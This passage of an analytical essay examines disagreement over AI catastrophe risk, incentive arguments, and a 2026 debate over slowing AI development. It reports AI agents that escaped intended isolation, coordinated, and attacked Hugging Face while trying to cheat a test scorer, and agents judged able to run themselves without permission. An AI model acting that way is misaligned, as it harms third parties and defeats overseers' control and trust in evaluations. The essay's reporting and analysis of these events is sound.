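Rosenberg and colleagues scored each crux by how much its answer was expected to change people's estimates. In one of their illustrations, a person whose estimate is 25% thinks there is a 20% chance that a reassuring event will happen by 2030. If it does, her estimate will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates average 25%, as they must if her present estimate is consistent.

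One of the best cruxes for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find such abilities before 2030. Examples included an AI's ability to copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if the testers found these abilities, and the concerned group would become less worried if they didn't. For the median pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. No single crux that would resolve by 2030 accounted for more than roughly 5–10% of the disagreement. The researchers didn't ask how people would respond if several cruxes came true together, which might change estimates by more.

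Part of the reason is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a one in ten chance of ever going above 1%, because the average of the possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%. Even an open-minded sceptic will therefore look stubborn by this measure. The two groups also cared about different things. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that do harm in seeking power.

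Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap either, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both sides also thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. They disagreed about speed, as the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of terrible outcomes, the median probabilities were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

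The study didn't measure participants' attachment to any remedy, so it can't show whether attachment kept the groups from agreeing. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as one possible explanation, alongside differences in worldview. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, so low estimates don't always go with opposition to remedies. The study had 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so the medians are weak evidence of how AI experts in general would respond to such an exercise.

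A highly informative crux for each group was whether its own members would change their minds. The researchers think people probably take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. Each person can reasonably do this, but an outsider who then counts them all as independent sources will overestimate the amount of evidence.

The study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). A search for news up to December 2026 found no formal resolution of any of its cruxes. The closest thing to an answer to METR's question is METR's own *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, which assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to a summary of the report, these agents plausibly had both a reason and a chance to start running themselves without permission on a small scale, but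 they couldn't have made such an operation very hard to shut down. A concerned reader could count this as a partial yes, while a sceptic could object that the difficulty of shutting it down is what matters. Rosenberg and colleagues had foreseen this problem: people who expect AI to be dangerous imagine an alarming yes, while sceptics imagine one that meets the criteria only on a technicality.

### Arguments from incentives

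People who distrust AI safety groups point out that the groups' jobs, donations and standing depend on the risk being high. Defenders reply that safety research is a poor career for anyone who wants to be rich or famous, and that safety researchers could easily find other work. They also say that the accusation is too easy to reverse, since AI developers gain profits and status if the risk seems low, and that one could make the same complaint about anybody who studies nuclear war or climate change.

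The reply about careers is convincing for people deciding whether to enter the field. It is less convincing for someone who has been there for ten years and would lose friends and a reputation by leaving. Because the accusation is so easy to reverse, incentives alone can't settle who is right, but they may still affect either side.

AI companies face accusations of both exaggerating the danger and hiding it. Huang said that frightening people creates demand. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the leading companies "a cartel by any other name" for wanting an exemption from competition rules so that they could slow down together. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slowdown, though he allowed that the concern might be genuine. Companies also have a reason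 to keep quiet, because calling their own products dangerous invites regulation and lawsuits.

| Who is speaking | A reason to overstate the danger | A reason to understate it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety group | Donations and standing depend on it | Access to companies depends on good relations |
| Leading AI company | The product seems powerful, and new rules may hold back rivals | Regulation, liability and lost sales |
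| AI company that is catching up | New rules may slow the leaders | A slowdown may stop it from catching up |
| Chip-maker | Few, unless safety work needs more chips | A slowdown would reduce sales |
| Critic of extinction forecasts | A dramatic change of mind would attract attention | A reputation for deflating claims about AI |

If the head of a leading AI company gives a warning, a reader may not know whether to treat it like the campaigner's or the enthusiast's. A reader who finds the two equally plausible can average their probabilities of giving a warning, which gives 0.695 if the risk is high and 0.305 if it is low. The ratio is about 2.3, which raises the reader's probability that the risk is high from 10% to about 20%. This is a larger increase than the campaigner's warning would justify and a much smaller one than the enthusiast's would.

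The Indian Express also reports a different argument about motive, from the technology investor David Sacks. He said the easiest way for companies not to build superintelligence is to agree not to build it, and that demanding their preferred regulations first would look like blackmail. This is a fair challenge to a company that could stop the danger by itself. But suppose five companies each contribute 2 percentage points to an r0 of 10%. A company that stops alone bears all the losses from stopping and removes at most 2 points of risk, or less if its rivals hire its engineers and win its customers. A sincere company would therefore ask for a rule that binds everyone, but so would a company that wanted to protect its lead, so the request is weak evidence of motive.

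Some people answer such accusations by giving something up. Zvi's *AI #195*, a newsletter from November 2026, reports that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had drawn wide attention to safety concerns, pledged to donate his equity. Such a sacrifice makes it less likely that someone issued a warning for money, but it doesn't show that the warning is correct. Sincere people can still distort the evidence, and the survey experiment on political reasoning described earlier found that values distorted beliefs where payments did not.

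### The 2026 dispute over slowing AI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was advancing too quickly for researchers to build it safely. He cited early signs of AI systems that improve themselves, and an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Alberto describes the three stages of Amodei's plan in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, then labs in democratic countries would coordinate, and eventually there would be some international coordination that included China. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon said they agreed.

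Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected calls for an industry slowdown. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he thinks every lab already has good reason to train its models at a safe pace and can do so by itself. He said that companies face significant liability for harm, and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without asking anyone else to do the same. He also argued that users would not want agents that ignored their instructions (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026).

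Neither report quotes Zuckerberg on how likely a catastrophe is. He and Amodei disagree at least partly about the remedy, as do others in the dispute. The table sorts some of their claims by which term of the decision rule they concern.

| Who | Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI is advancing too fast for researchers to build it safely | r0 |
| Zuckerberg | Liability and customers already push labs towards a safe pace | r0, because the baseline includes what companies do anyway |
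| Huang | People build AI systems, so people can control them | r0 |
| Sacks | Companies can stop without new rules | Whether the remedy adds anything |
| ChinaTalk | A slowdown probably wouldn't cost the United States its lead | The remedy's cost and r1 |

Huang's claim comes from ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The last row summarises ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026), which estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American labs and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. Chinese labs would therefore have less to copy if American labs slowed down. If this is right, a slowdown should be more attractive to people who opposed it only because they feared losing to China, but the analysis gives them no reason to think AI is more dangerous.

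Evidence about AI risk is easy to confuse with arguments for a remedy. Amodei told an interviewer that exponential growth in AI was a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). People can measure the growth, but his statement adds two judgements, that the growth is a warning of risk and that the remedy is to slow down.

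METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best evidence in the dispute that a reader can separate from any remedy. It was published on 26 August, before Amodei's essay. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack on Hugging Face. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another during a cybersecurity test, had worked out how to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Many of them had mistakenly been given impossible tasks.

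These findings are the same whether or not anyone slows AI down, but they have limits. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about the text. In a LessWrong discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a reader criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

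METR also has a preferred remedy. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. That could tempt METR to make the incident look important, while its need for good relations with companies could tempt it to be gentle. The counts of agents and messages are harder to distort in either direction than a P(doom) estimate would be.

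People have drawn different conclusions from the same attack. Amodei saw it as a reason to slow down. Hugging Face's Clément Delangue argued for more openness, saying that a handful of labs couldn't solve AI safety behind closed doors. METR wants investigations. The attack is therefore useful for the remedy swap, because someone who takes it seriously only when it supports one of these proposals is probably judging the proposal rather than the attack.

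METR's report doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, so the reader has to judge how far the attack should raise r0. If a reader thinks such an attack was twice as likely in a world where the risk is high as in one where it is low, an r0 of 10% should rise to about 18%. The reader should make that change only once. Amodei's essay cites the attack, OpenAI's report on it drew partly on METR's work, and the executives who agreed with Amodei had all heard about it, so their statements are not separate confirmations.

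The attack is also relevant to Zuckerberg's argument. Customers can reject a product that ignores their instructions, but these agents were running in an internal test, where no customer could object. Liability still applied, but it didn't prevent the attack. Meta's delay of Muse and OpenAI's decision to pause training for a little over two weeks are evidence for his side, since neither company waited for an agreement. A reader can conclude that companies do slow down on their own, at least for a while, but that market pressure may be weakest before release.

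The same checks apply to critics of extinction forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that track records can't validate estimates of rare disasters is largely mathematical, so readers can test it themselves. But until the two publish their reasons for claiming that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, readers have to take that claim on trust. Narayanan and Kapoor, too, have a public position to defend, as critics of exaggerated claims about AI. A reader could swap the remedy by asking whether they would accept equally uncertain reasoning if it favoured a restriction.

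Events since September have made a coordinated slowdown look less likely. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the idea. In October, Forlini (2026) argued in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Meta's progress had ended any hope of a coordinated slowdown, because such efforts fail if one party refuses to take part. Anyone who had counted on a slowdown should have raised p in response and left r0 unchanged.

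On 30 November, Amodei published a second part of his essay and announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he now wanted federal law to require risk assessments before each new training run and before companies use a model internally, which would cover cases like the July attack. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public 11 days earlier, and some readers of the first essay had called it marketing for that sale. He repeated the warning after the sale, which counts a little against this explanation, but a listed company still cares about its share price, and a law that binds its rivals could still help it. The delay is stronger evidence than an essay that he believes the warning, because it requires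 Anthropic to give something up, though the company's smaller-scale research has continued.

In Amodei's case, a reader could replace the remedy with a rule that slowed only the leading company. In Zuckerberg's case, the replacement could be a rule that bound every company at a time when Meta was far ahead. Outsiders can't know whether either man's view of the danger would change, and guessing at their motives won't help a reader estimate r0. Supporting a slowdown also doesn't require a high estimate. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) offers people who want AI to advance quickly a case for slowing down, under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

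The dispute has also produced some claims that people can check later. Amodei said Anthropic would extend its delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. Zuckerberg said Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving people rather than to AI that improves itself, which an outside auditor could verify. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using *perplexity* to coordinate a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text, so it is lower for models that predict better. OpenAI has shared figures for its own models over time, according to Zvi's *AI #197*. These figures could show whether progress is slowing, but they measure ability, not danger. Perplexity could serve as a crux only if supporters and opponents of a slowdown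 said now which figures, by which date, would change their estimates of r0.
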